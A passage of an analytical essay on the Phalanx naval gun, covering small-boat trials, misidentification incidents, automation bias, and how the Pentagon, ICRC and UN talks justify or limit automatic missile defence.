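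The Navy thought this was unfair. An official told Breaking Defense (2016) that Coronado had repelled the attack without its Hellfire missiles, which the Navy had not yet fitted. A year later, DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* noted that the Navy expected to meet its original requirement against boats only with a later package of weapons, due to start operational testing in fiscal 2018. This supports the Navy's point that the ship was incomplete, but also suggests that guns alone were not enough.

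Three engagements are too few to estimate a failure rate. Attackers got through in two of them, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent. A very low rate is unlikely, though, because if attackers got through only one time in ten, two or more breaches in three engagements would happen about 3 per cent of the time.

Some of these faults would not affect Phalanx, because it has its own radars and camera and does not need the ship's network to aim. It also fires 15 times as fast as the gun that Army Recognition describes. But Coronado's 57 mm gun can start hitting boats several kilometres further out, and the ship could fire several guns at once. A ship with a single Phalanx would have to stop the same boats one after another in the last kilometre and a half. The result is at least consistent with the earlier Naval Postgraduate School simulation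 of boats attacking a cruiser.

The trials also didn't test the hardest part of the operator's job, which is deciding whether a boat is hostile. Everyone aboard knew that boats would attack, and presumably no ordinary traffic was mixed in with them. Coronado's crew had trouble stopping the boats in time even without having to make that decision.

### Small boats in the 2026 fighting

The war between the United States and Iran has involved many attacks on small boats, but little of the public record covers the use of ships' guns. On 4 May 2026, Army Apache and Navy Seahawk helicopters sank six boats that the US military said were threatening merchant ships. Phalanx's range is too short for that task. According to TWZ's *U.S. AH-64 Apache, MH-60 Seahawk Helicopters Sink Six Iranian Boats*, helicopters suit it partly because they can fly low and slowly enough to spot and identify small moving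 targets.

The two sides disagree about what the helicopters hit. Michigan Public's *The U.S. attempt to open the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports an Iranian military commander's claim that US forces struck two small civilian cargo boats and killed five civilians. In Dawn's *Iranian media says US killed 5 civilians in Hormuz Strait operation* (2026), an Iranian official says the boats were sailing from Khasab in Oman towards Iran. Cargo boats do make that crossing, so the Iranian account is plausible, but neither article offers independent evidence, and both governments have reasons to slant their accounts.

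The 7 May fight in the Strait of Hormuz is the only one known to have involved Phalanx during an attack by boats. CBS News reported that Apache helicopters were also firing Hellfire missiles, so even if Phalanx fired at the boats, the outcome shows little about how well it stops them.

Later cases don't help assess the gun either. Naval Today's *US forces strike more than 60 Iran's small attack boats* (2026) describes a wave of retaliatory strikes in July, not a ship defending itself against an approaching boat. The Navy also fired at an Iranian vessel near an aircraft carrier, but The Maritime Executive could not establish what kind of vessel it was (*U.S. Navy Shot at an Iranian Vessel That Got Too Close*).

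Another dispute over boats' identity arose in September, when the US military said it had destroyed two small Iranian boats that were trying to seize an unmanned American surveillance craft. Iranian state media had reported the day before that two fishing boats had been attacked and several fishermen were missing (Toropin 2026, *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*). The two reports probably describe the same event, and both could be partly right, since fishermen might try to tow away an unfamiliar eight-metre craft and a military crew might use a fishing boat.

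### What the infrared picture shows

The thermal picture shows an operator a boat's outline and movement, a warm engine or exhaust, and the people on deck. A weapon may stand out if it is warmer or cooler than its surroundings, but a cold rifle on a cold deck may be almost invisible. According to Martin's briefing, the camera provides "Visual Target ID". That description is reasonable if it means telling a boat from a helicopter, but recognising an attacker is much harder.

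A boat heading straight for the ship also looks smaller on camera than its length suggests, because the operator sees the bow, which may be only two or three metres wide. The table gives estimated widths, in pixels, for some of Raytheon's test targets in the current camera's narrow view, assuming typical target widths and perfect conditions.

| Target, seen from the front | Assumed width | At 5 km | At 1,490 m | At 500 m |
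|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35-foot boat | 3 m | 11 pixels | 37 pixels | 110 pixels |
| 18-foot boat | 2 m | 7 pixels | 25 pixels | 73 pixels |
| Jet ski | 1.2 m | 4 pixels | 15 pixels | 44 pixels |
| Swimmer's head | 0.2 m | less than 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 7 pixels |

At five kilometres, an 18-foot boat heading for the ship looks like a blob. At the gun's maximum effective range, the operator can probably make out the boat's shape and see that people are aboard. By 500 metres the operator may be able to see what they are holding, but a boat travelling at 40 knots would reach the ship in 24 seconds.

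A sharper picture would help with the shape and the objects on deck, but it would not show intent. Explosives under a deck look the same as cargo, and the boat that attacked USS Cole did not appear hostile to the crew watching it. US forces have also treated an ordinary-looking vessel as hostile because of what they believed it was doing. On 6 October 2026, in the Gulf of Oman, they destroyed a dhow, a traditional wooden boat common in the region. According to *U.S. Forces Destroy Iranian-Linked Dhow Accused of Targeting Navy Ships* (Schuler, 2026), they did so because they believed it was watching American warships and helping Iran to target them. A thermal picture alone could not have established that.

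### Harmless boats that crews fired on

Two shootings show how crews can misjudge small boats at close range. On the night of 24 March 2008, the cargo ship Global Patriot, under charter to the US Navy, was near the southern end of the Suez Canal when small boats approached to sell goods to the crew, as they often do there. A Navy security team aboard fired what the Navy called warning shots and killed an Egyptian man in one of the boats. The Navy at first believed the shots had hurt nobody.

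On 16 July 2012, a small motorboat approached the Navy supply ship USNS Rappahannock off Dubai in daylight. A security team on the ship fired a .50-calibre machine gun, killing an Indian fisherman and wounding three others. The Navy said the boat had ignored warnings, but survivors said they had received none.

Phalanx did not fire in either case, and no computer chose the target. The gunners made the mistake even though they could see the boats directly, and in 2012 it was daylight. A Phalanx operator watching a thermal picture from inside the ship would see less detail at the same distance, but might start watching further out and feel less exposed. The consequences of a wrong decision would differ more than the view, because Phalanx fires 50 rounds in one second at its lower rate, and the operator has no obvious way to fire just a few aimed shots across the bow.

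Part of the problem is that when few approaching boats are hostile, most of those that crews judge hostile can be harmless, even if the crews are usually right. Suppose that one in every thousand boats that approach warships is hostile, and that crews recognise 90 per cent of attackers and mistake 5 per cent of harmless boats for attackers. Out of 100,000 approaches, they would correctly identify 90 attackers and misjudge 4,995 harmless boats, so fewer than 2 per cent of the boats they judged hostile would be attacking. In a battle in which half the approaching boats were hostile, about 95 per cent of the boats the same crews judged hostile would be.

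Warnings greatly improve these odds. If 99 per cent of the misjudged boats turned away when warned, and every attacker kept coming, about 50 harmless boats and the 90 attackers would remain. About 64 per cent of the remaining boats would be attackers. These rates are invented for illustration, but they show why crews in peacetime question and warn a boat before shooting at it.

In May 2021, thirteen fast boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard approached US vessels in the Strait of Hormuz. The Coast Guard cutter Maui fired about 30 warning shots from a .50-calibre machine gun, some when the boats were 300 yards (274 metres) away and the rest at 150 yards (137 metres). The Pentagon said the boats then broke off.

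The Naval Postgraduate School simulation set its keep-out line at 500 metres. A crew that fired to destroy anything inside that distance would have attacked all 13 boats. Maui's crew waited and learned that the boats would turn away, but this was risky because a boat doing 40 knots covers 137 metres in less than seven seconds. Waiting longer makes a crew more likely to judge a boat correctly but less likely to stop it if it is hostile.

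### Aircraft that crews mistook for attackers

Crews have also made mistakes with far better sensors than a camera. In the Vincennes disaster of 1988, the cruiser's crew mistook a climbing airliner for a fighter descending towards the ship. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the climb correctly. Under the stress of a surface battle, crew members reading and relaying the data reported a descent, and the captain fired two SM-2 missiles partly because of those reports.

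In the more recent case, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was escorting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On 22 December 2024, after a Houthi attack with drones and cruise missiles, Gettysburg fired SM-2 missiles at two American F/A-18F fighters. One missile destroyed a jet, and another narrowly missed the second. Nobody died or suffered a major injury, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

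The jet that Gettysburg destroyed was a refuelling aircraft descending towards the carrier. Aboard the cruiser, it was labelled as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The pilot saw the SM-2 coming and at first assumed it was meant for a Houthi weapon.

The Navy's 152-page investigation blamed a quick series of mistakes on top of a longer pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). It concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it, Task & Purpose reports. The crew and equipment that should have corrected the captain's understanding of the situation had also failed.

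Both ships used long-range missiles, so neither case measures how well Phalanx or its operators perform. They do show that an operator can deliberately fire and still badly misidentify the target. Phalanx's camera might help in a case like Gettysburg's if the aircraft came close enough. At five kilometres, an F/A-18 seen from the front would be about 50 pixels wide, far wider than a cruise missile. But ships usually fire an SM-2 at much longer range, and a jet five kilometres away, approaching at 200 metres per second, would give the Phalanx operator less than 18 seconds before it came within effective range.

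A camera helps only if someone looks at the picture before accepting the label on the radar screen. In the minutes after a missile attack, a crew that already believes a contact is hostile may see little reason to check the camera.

### When operators trust the machine too much

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily *automation bias*. In a 1999 laboratory experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flying task. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed about 41 per cent of the events the aid failed to point out, while students without the aid missed about 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students had been told the gauges were reliable.

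The students were not trained sailors, and nobody's life depended on their answers. But the groups differed only in the aid, so the experiment isolates a problem that real incidents cannot. It also shows that an operator can fail either by overlooking a threat the machine has not flagged or by shooting at something harmless because the machine recommended it.

In a more recent study with a task closer to naval defence, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew very little about AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with more knowledge. This suggests that a brief introduction to an automated system may make operators overconfident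 in it, although a survey of the public is only weak evidence about military crews.

These findings apply most directly to Phalanx's manual anti-air mode, where an operator without independent information adds little by approving the computer's recommendation. Douer and Meyer make this precise by measuring how much of the uncertainty about the outcome remains once the machine's part is known:

*human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)*

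H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Z is the outcome, here whether the gun fires, and Y is everything the machine measured and recommended. An operator who always follows the recommendation has a share of zero, because the recommendation then determines the outcome. If the computer recommends firing half the time and the operator overrules it at random 5 per cent of the time, the share rises to about 29 per cent.

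That example also shows that the measure can rise without better decisions, because overruling the machine at random increases the operator's share of the outcome. To improve decisions, the operator needs information that the machine lacks and a reason to use it.

In surface mode the camera picture supplies such information and the computer recommends no target, so the experiments on automation bias apply less directly. An operator may instead wrongly assume that the tracker is still following the right boat, or that a contact labelled hostile on the ship's radar display is hostile. Gettysburg's crew acted on a wrong label, while people on Vincennes had correct data but overlooked or misread it. Simply training operators to trust machines less would help with mistakes like Gettysburg's but could make those like Vincennes's worse.

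### Would more automation help?

One response to these cases is that human error is the problem. This has some force, because machines measure movement more accurately than stressed people do. A computer would have detected that the airliner near Vincennes was climbing. Software could, for instance, check an operator's report of an aircraft's height against the radar and display a prominent warning before the ship fires if the two disagree.

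Both aircraft could have passed the three motion tests that Phalanx's computer uses to decide whether to fire, if they had come close enough for it to engage them. Identification signals could help, because a well-designed system could block firing when it receives one, as long as the equipment is working.

The computer would have much less information about small boats. Most fishing boats carry no military identification equipment, and many carry no automatic transmitter, which would leave only speed, heading and shape. The simulation's 35-knot rule would flag smugglers as well as attackers, and it would have missed the boat that bombed USS Cole, which came alongside slowly.

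Changing the speed limit would reduce one of these errors but increase the other. Smugglers and attackers differ in their intent, which neither a radar nor an operator can observe directly. The operator can, however, ask for a radio call, a flare or a warning shot and watch how the boat responds. A computer could be programmed to follow the same steps, but someone would have to specify in advance which responses prove that a boat is attacking, including when its crew has no radio, does not understand the warning or has lost control of the engine.

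## Why automatic missile defence was accepted

The US Navy had been using Phalanx for 32 years when the Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. The reasons people now give for accepting automatic missile defence mostly date from that year or later. Officials, campaigners and scholars were worried about newer weapons and had to work out whether the old ones raised the same problem. Between them, they relied on six conditions:

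- The target is an object with nobody in it.
- There is no time for a person to decide on each shot.
- The target looks and moves like little else.
- Civilians are unlikely to be near.
- The weapon defends a ship or base with people in it.
- A person can switch the weapon off.

Danger to the crew and lack of time to react are reasons for automatic fire. The conditions on the target and civilians make a mistake less likely or less harmful, and the off switch limits how long a mistake can last.

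A simple comparison shows how the conditions depend on one another. Suppose a contact has passed the computer's tests, and the only concern is how many people die. Automatic fire is then better than operator approval when

*h × d × S > (1 − h) × w × T*

On the left, h is the chance that the contact is hostile, d is the extra chance that it hits the ship if the gun waits for an operator, and S is the number of people a hit would kill. On the right, w is the extra chance that the gun fires on a harmless contact when nobody has to approve, and T is the number of people that mistake would kill.

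Suppose a contact is hostile nine times in ten, waiting for an operator adds 20 percentage points to the chance that a hostile contact hits the ship, and a hit kills 20 sailors. Waiting then causes 3.6 expected deaths. Suppose also that an operator would catch half of the mistaken attacks on harmless contacts. If the harmless contact would be a friendly two-seat jet, the operator prevents 0.1 expected deaths. If it would be an airliner with 290 people aboard, like the one USS Vincennes shot down, the operator prevents 14.5, and automatic fire is the worse choice.

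These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for automatic fire depends on what else could pass the tests as well as on the need for speed. When an operator has so little time that approval is a formality, w falls close to zero and leaving the operator out loses little.

### No time to decide

The US Navy justifies automatic fire mainly by its speed. Kunstmann's article describes "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". The article lists aircraft as well as missiles among the targets, so its case for automatic fire does not depend on the target having no one on board.

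The phrase is a little too strong for a single subsonic missile, which leaves an operator about 25 seconds. It fits a supersonic missile, one that the ship detects late, or several missiles at once.

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 policy. In the book *Army of None* (2018) and earlier papers, Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that fire by themselves under human supervision. These countries have such weapons because an attack may come too fast, or with too many weapons at once, for people to approve each shot. Scharre also stresses that the crew is normally present and can physically disable the weapon if it stops responding to commands. This is a stronger safeguard than an override button, which depends on the same software that may have failed.

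### The Pentagon's exemption

The 2012 policy, Directive 3000.09, defined an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Phalanx fits this definition in automatic mode but probably counts as semi-autonomous in manual mode.

Under the directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but some supervised defensive weapons are exempt. In January 2023, the Pentagon replaced the directive with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) examines the new version as the first major update. The table compares the exemptions in the two versions, using DefenseScoop (2023) for the later wording.

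| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Permitted targets | Any, except "humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| Kind of attack | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same, for defending bases and crewed platforms |
| What the weapon may defend | Manned installations and manned platforms | Installations and their personnel, platforms with people aboard, and deployed drones and robotic vehicles |
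| Position of the weapon | On the platform it defends | On the platform or networked with it |

The change from "human" to "operator" in the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon matters least, because an operator is still a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the rest of the definition stayed the same.

The new wording on targets makes less difference than it seems to. "Materiel" means equipment, which includes a crewed jet or a motorboat with five people in it. The 2012 wording had the same gap, because a weapon that selects an aircraft has arguably not selected a human as its target. Both versions exclude a gun that picks out individual people, but neither requires a targeted vehicle to be unoccupied.

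The 2012 exemption applied only if there were people in the base, ship or vehicle being defended. The biggest change, made in 2023, is that a weapon can also qualify by protecting a drone. DefenseScoop's summary does not say that the drone must be facing a time-critical or saturation attack. The case for speed is weaker here, because a late decision would lose a machine rather than a crew. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop armed ground robots.

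The phrase "time-critical or saturation" covers two separate reasons for automatic defence. One is speed, which applies even to a single fast missile, and the other is the number of attackers, which can be enough even if each one is slow enough for an operator to judge.

Under US policy, a weapon outside the exemption has to go through the senior review, where officials could still approve it. The exemption therefore shows which weapons the Pentagon thought needed less scrutiny, but is weaker evidence of which weapons the Pentagon considered acceptable.

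### Munitions, objects and military objectives

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic came closest to requiring that the target have no people in it. Their report *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, discussed Phalanx alongside land-based defences against rockets. It described these systems as a step towards autonomy, but one that seemed less dangerous to civilians because they were stationary, defensive and built to destroy munitions.

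This judgement was provisional. The two organisations questioned whether a person with a few seconds to veto the computer was really supervising it, and recommended further study. Their reasons also apply better to a fixed gun on a base than to Phalanx, which moves with its warship and can fire automatically at aircraft.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, gave such defences their own category in a 2014 essay: weapons that "sense and react to military objects", or SARMO. They intercept fast inanimate objects such as missiles and shells. Sharkey's list of their common features includes:

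- a fixed base, which can be a crewed ship;
- a small set of actions, programmed in advance;
- predictable surroundings with little clutter and very little risk to civilians;
- constant human monitoring, so that someone can shut the weapon down quickly;
- use only in defence against direct attack by military objects.

Sharkey covers more of the six conditions than any of the others. But "military objects" is a wider term than "inanimate objects", since it also includes a fighter aircraft with a pilot. The examples are all munitions, which suggests that Sharkey meant only inanimate objects.

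The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, took a different approach in its position of May 2021. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot predict. For the rest, it recommended four kinds of limit:

- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates;
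- on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- on the way people and machines work together, so that people can supervise the weapon, step in and switch it off in time.

The ICRC explained its limit on targets more fully in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Some objects are military only for a while. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon strikes it. A missile has no civilian use, so the decision to switch on a weapon against such targets is less likely to be out of date when the weapon fires.

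The ICRC lists missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as examples of objects that are military by nature. Tanks and warships have crews, so the ICRC does not require a target to be unoccupied. Its proposed ban covers weapons triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. The motion criteria Phalanx uses to select targets fit a missile or an aircraft, not a person.

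The first condition therefore has a strict form and a loose one. The strict form comes from Human Rights Watch and Sharkey, who had in mind munitions, which never carry people. The loose form, used by the Pentagon and the ICRC, excludes people as targets but allows at least some targets that contain people. Only the loose form fits what Phalanx could do from the beginning.

### What the off switch can do

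Most of these sources rely on a person being able to stop the weapon, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no time to decide. An operator who cannot approve a shot in nine seconds can hardly recognise a mistake and cancel the shot in that time. Sharkey accepts this, and says that once such a weapon is on, people can control little more than when to turn it off.

The switch is more useful when the crew has minutes or hours to act. A captain can turn automatic mode off when a friendly helicopter is due back or the ship enters a busy strait. If the gun starts tracking an airliner, the crew can stop the gun before the airliner comes within range, and after one mistaken shot they can prevent a second. For a single fast contact, the main protection against a mistaken shot is the decision whether to turn automatic mode on, which depends on how well the crew knows what may fly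 towards the ship.

The condition about civilians supports accepting automatic missile defence, because a fast, low contact far out at sea is rarely harmless. The ICRC and Sharkey state this condition explicitly. The Pentagon's exemption omits it, but that does not mean the Pentagon ignored civilians, since other American rules on the use of force still protect them.

### How the UN talks define these weapons

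Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted elements of a possible agreement.

Whether to count existing defences like Phalanx as lethal autonomous weapons was disputed from early on. The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons (GGE on LAWS) listed the question among the controversial points in a briefing on the Dutch government site Netherlands and You. The group postponed the decision in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December that year, which defined a lethal autonomous weapon broadly but left room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of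 systems".

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the new definition, which covers a combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without an operator's intervention.

Phalanx in automatic mode appears to meet this definition because it could kill an aircraft's crew. A gun that could hit only missiles might not meet it, because destroying a missile does not normally kill anyone.

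The Phalanx's defensive role does not exempt it from the definition. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing day, the chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals to make a system's purpose or primary function decisive but had not adopted them.

The chair also explained that the definition applies if people set only a class of targets and the system picks from it. This describes automatic mode. The definition seems not to apply when the people carrying out the attack have chosen a specific target or group, as an operator does in surface mode. But because Phalanx has both modes, a definition based on capability may still cover the gun when the crew has selected surface mode.

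Sari also objects that, because the experts dropped the requirement that the parts be "functionally integrated", a distant sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon simply by being able to send data to one. This matters little for a Phalanx that works alone with its own radars, but the limits of the weapon are less clear on a ship whose combat system directs the gun.

Meeting the definition does not make a weapon unlawful. The December draft banned weapons that crews could not use in line with humanitarian law, and asked states to control the others through measures such as:

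- limiting the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the number of engagements;
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself;
- keeping it within a defined perimeter and using it only against "military objects".

Phalanx could probably satisfy these when it fires at missiles on the open sea. Its range is short, the crew can override it, and a full magazine allows only seconds of fire. The perimeter is the hardest to satisfy, because rounds that miss keep going. The draft also called for states to review changes to existing weapons that significantly affect how they identify, select and engage targets. A future upgrade that let Phalanx fire automatically at new kinds of target would come under that provision.

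The experts asked whether users could foresee and control the weapon's effects, whatever the reason for automating it. None of the draft's measures depended on a lack of time or on the weapon defending people.

By August 2026 the text no longer contained the limit on targets. The ICRC urged the experts to restore it, as a restriction to military objectives by nature, and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Without these, it argued, the text would do much less to address the specific risks of such weapons. In September, Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced partly fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published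 on its law blog on 3 December, still called for the ban.

### What the November 2026 conference decided

The experts' report went to the treaty's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. By then, more than 70 states had backed the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

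The conference did not give them a negotiating mandate. It agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding. A majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that the wording weakened over the last night. At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

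Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Phalanx therefore remains subject to the existing law of armed conflict, and states have neither banned automatic missile defence nor written an exception for it.

### States that operate Phalanx

The governments whose navies use the gun disagree about new rules. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the United States maintains that existing law is enough and opposes a binding agreement, as does Russia, which does not use Phalanx. Le Poidevin (2026) reported that on the last day of the experts' talks, opposition from these two countries made diplomats doubt that there would be any agreement.

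Japan also helped to block progress towards binding rules at the previous review conference, according to The Japan Times (2021). In 2026 it concentrated on the definition, and a United Nations transcript records its support for adding the words "with lethal force", which it said would not limit the definition to systems that kill. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that South Korea had proposed similar words a few days earlier. South Korea wanted to meet other delegations' concerns without reopening the whole debate.

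Britain welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but its statement at the preparatory meeting did not call for a treaty. In 2023 Australia, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and others had proposed draft articles based on existing humanitarian law.

Turkey's statement is the most relevant to ship defence. Turkey stated that the text's section on human control does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised in advance, "including for self-protection and navigation". It added that the text should not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This closely describes automatic mode. Turkey also opposed using the experts' work as the basis for a binding agreement.

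New Zealand, whose two frigates carry Phalanx, took nearly the opposite view. It was one of seven countries that led the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. During the talks on the definition, it wanted any exclusion to be narrow and said excluded systems should still be subject to other relevant safeguards.

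New Zealand could probably support a strict treaty on autonomous weapons without giving up Phalanx. Even the ICRC's proposals would let a ship fire automatically at missiles, as long as the crew could supervise the weapon and foresee its effects. The states that oppose a treaty may be more concerned about weapons they have yet to build than about Phalanx.

### Six conditions, but no single rule

The table shows how far each source relies on each condition. "Partly" means the source uses a weaker or less direct form of the condition, and a dash means the condition plays no clear part in the source's argument. The UN row refers to the December 2025 draft.

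| Source | Nobody in the target | No time to decide | Distinctive target | Few civilians near | Defends people | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunstmann | – | Yes | – | – | Partly | – |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012) | Partly | Yes, or a saturation attack | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Partly | Partly | – | – | Partly | Yes |
| *Losing Humanity* | Yes | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Doubtful |
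| Sharkey | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Scharre | Partly | Yes, or a saturation attack | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| ICRC | Partly | – | Partly | Yes | – | Yes |
| GGE on LAWS | – | – | Partly | Partly | – | Yes |

The Navy and the Pentagon justify automatic fire by the need for speed, while the ICRC and the UN experts start from the risk to people and do not treat speed as a justification. A missile attacking a warship on the open sea usually meets all six conditions, so these groups could accept automatic fire in that case without ever agreeing on which conditions were essential.

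## Does a wider target set undermine that acceptance?

Block 1B let Phalanx shoot at targets that don't meet most of the six conditions, but an operator controls fire against them. How much the upgrade undermines the case for automatic fire depends largely on whether people had accepted the gun itself or only one way of using it.

### Four targets against the six conditions

The table applies each condition to a crewed ship. A crewed jet flying at 250 metres per second gives the operator about 30 seconds, only slightly more than a subsonic missile.

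| Condition | Anti-ship missile | Attacking crewed jet | Slow drone | Small crewed boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the target | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| No time to decide | Passes if supersonic, detected late or in a group | Much the same as a subsonic missile | Fails for one, can pass for several | Fails for one, can pass for several |
| Distinctive target | Mostly passes | Partly, since friendly jets can fly the same way | Fails | Fails |
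| Few civilians near | Passes on the open sea | Passes on the open sea | Depends on air traffic | Usually fails near a coast |
| Defends people | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Off switch | Useful mainly before the attack | Useful mainly before the attack | Useful during the attack | Useful during the attack |

Only the missile comes close to passing all six. A single small boat near a coast fails four.

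Whether a drone meets the first condition is less certain than it seems, because the gun's radars cannot distinguish a slow drone from a light aircraft. A remote-controlled explosive boat raises the same problem, because it looks like a crewed boat from a few kilometres away.

The earlier comparison of expected deaths can show how much these differences matter. Rearranged, it gives the chance of a contact being hostile above which automatic fire costs fewer lives than waiting for an operator:

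*break-even chance = w × T ÷ (d × S + w × T)*

As before, d is how much waiting for approval raises the chance of a hit on the ship, and w is how much firing without approval raises the chance of a mistaken shot. S is the number of deaths a hit would cause, and T is the number a mistaken shot would cause. All the values in the table are invented, including the 20 sailors killed by a hit.

| Contact | d | w | T | Break-even chance |
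|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and low, on the open sea | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| One slow drone, or possibly a helicopter | 0.05 | 0.8 | 5 | 80% |
| One small boat | 0.02 | 0.9 | 4 | 90% |

In wartime, a fast, low contact heading for a warship far out at sea is very likely to exceed 20 per cent, while a small boat near a port in peacetime will fall far short of 90 per cent.

The formula leaves out the deaths of people aboard a hostile target, so it will not satisfy anyone who objects to a machine killing even an attacking crew.

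### Three claims about the wider target set

The premise at issue is that automatic fire is acceptable because the gun shoots at missiles, which carry nobody and arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. A critic could use the wider target set to make any of three claims:

- The premise was false, because Phalanx was never only a defence against missiles.
- The premise no longer covers the weapon as a whole, because the same mount now shoots at boats and helicopters with people in them.
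- The premise may still hold for missiles, but accepting Phalanx sets a precedent that makes automatic fire at other targets easier to accept.

The gun's history can settle whether the premise was false. Whether the premise still applies to the weapon depends on how crews control fire at the new targets. The effect of a precedent is much harder to establish, because that requires knowing why governments made their later choices.

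### Crewed aircraft were there first

Even campaigners against autonomous weapons have relied on the premise. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. One of its several reasons was that they "target munitions rather than people".

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air-defence systems, quotes and disputes this judgement. It also points out that guns such as Phalanx can engage small surface craft. But these craft are a weak counterexample, because an operator controls fire at them. Crewed aircraft are a better one, because Phalanx could engage them automatically before Block 1B.

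The danger to aircraft is real. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did. About a week later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. The system had 11 engagements in the campaign, and these two killed three aircrew.

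According to the British inquiry that Bode and Watts cite, the Patriot's classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat known from Iraq, which made the rules broader than necessary. Phalanx's three tests of motion are also broad, but the Patriot's error rate does not apply to Phalanx, because Phalanx has a far shorter range and usually fires out to sea, where a crew can more easily keep friendly jets away.

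The usual reply is that a jet diving at a ship behaves like a missile and leaves as little time to respond. That reply defends people who accepted Phalanx because of how fast its targets were, but not those who accepted it because it shot only at munitions, with nobody inside. Their premise was false because Phalanx could also shoot at crewed jets, regardless of the boats and drones that Block 1B added.

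The claim fails if acceptance rests on a looser premise, that the target must be plainly military and too fast for human approval. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) writes roughly that weapons like Phalanx have mainly faced "enemy missiles and military aircraft" in places where civilians are mostly absent.

### Accepting a mode instead of a machine

The case for Phalanx is that Block 1B matched the degree of automation to the target. The gun still engages missiles and fast aircraft automatically if the captain allows it, because they leave little time to react and resemble little else. An operator handles boats and slow aircraft because somebody has to look at them. If so, acceptance should apply to the automatic mode, used against fast contacts in suitable waters, and adding a second mode with more human control does not weaken that acceptance.

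*Target profiles* (2019) provides a good theoretical basis for this defence, although its publisher, the British campaign group Article 36, wants strict rules on autonomous weapons. The paper's author, Richard Moyes, sorts weapons by how they come to apply force. With an ordinary gun, a person decides that force should land at a particular place and time, even if a computer does the aiming. With a landmine or an automatic missile defence, a person only activates the system, which then applies force whenever its sensor readings match a set of conditions called the *target profile*.

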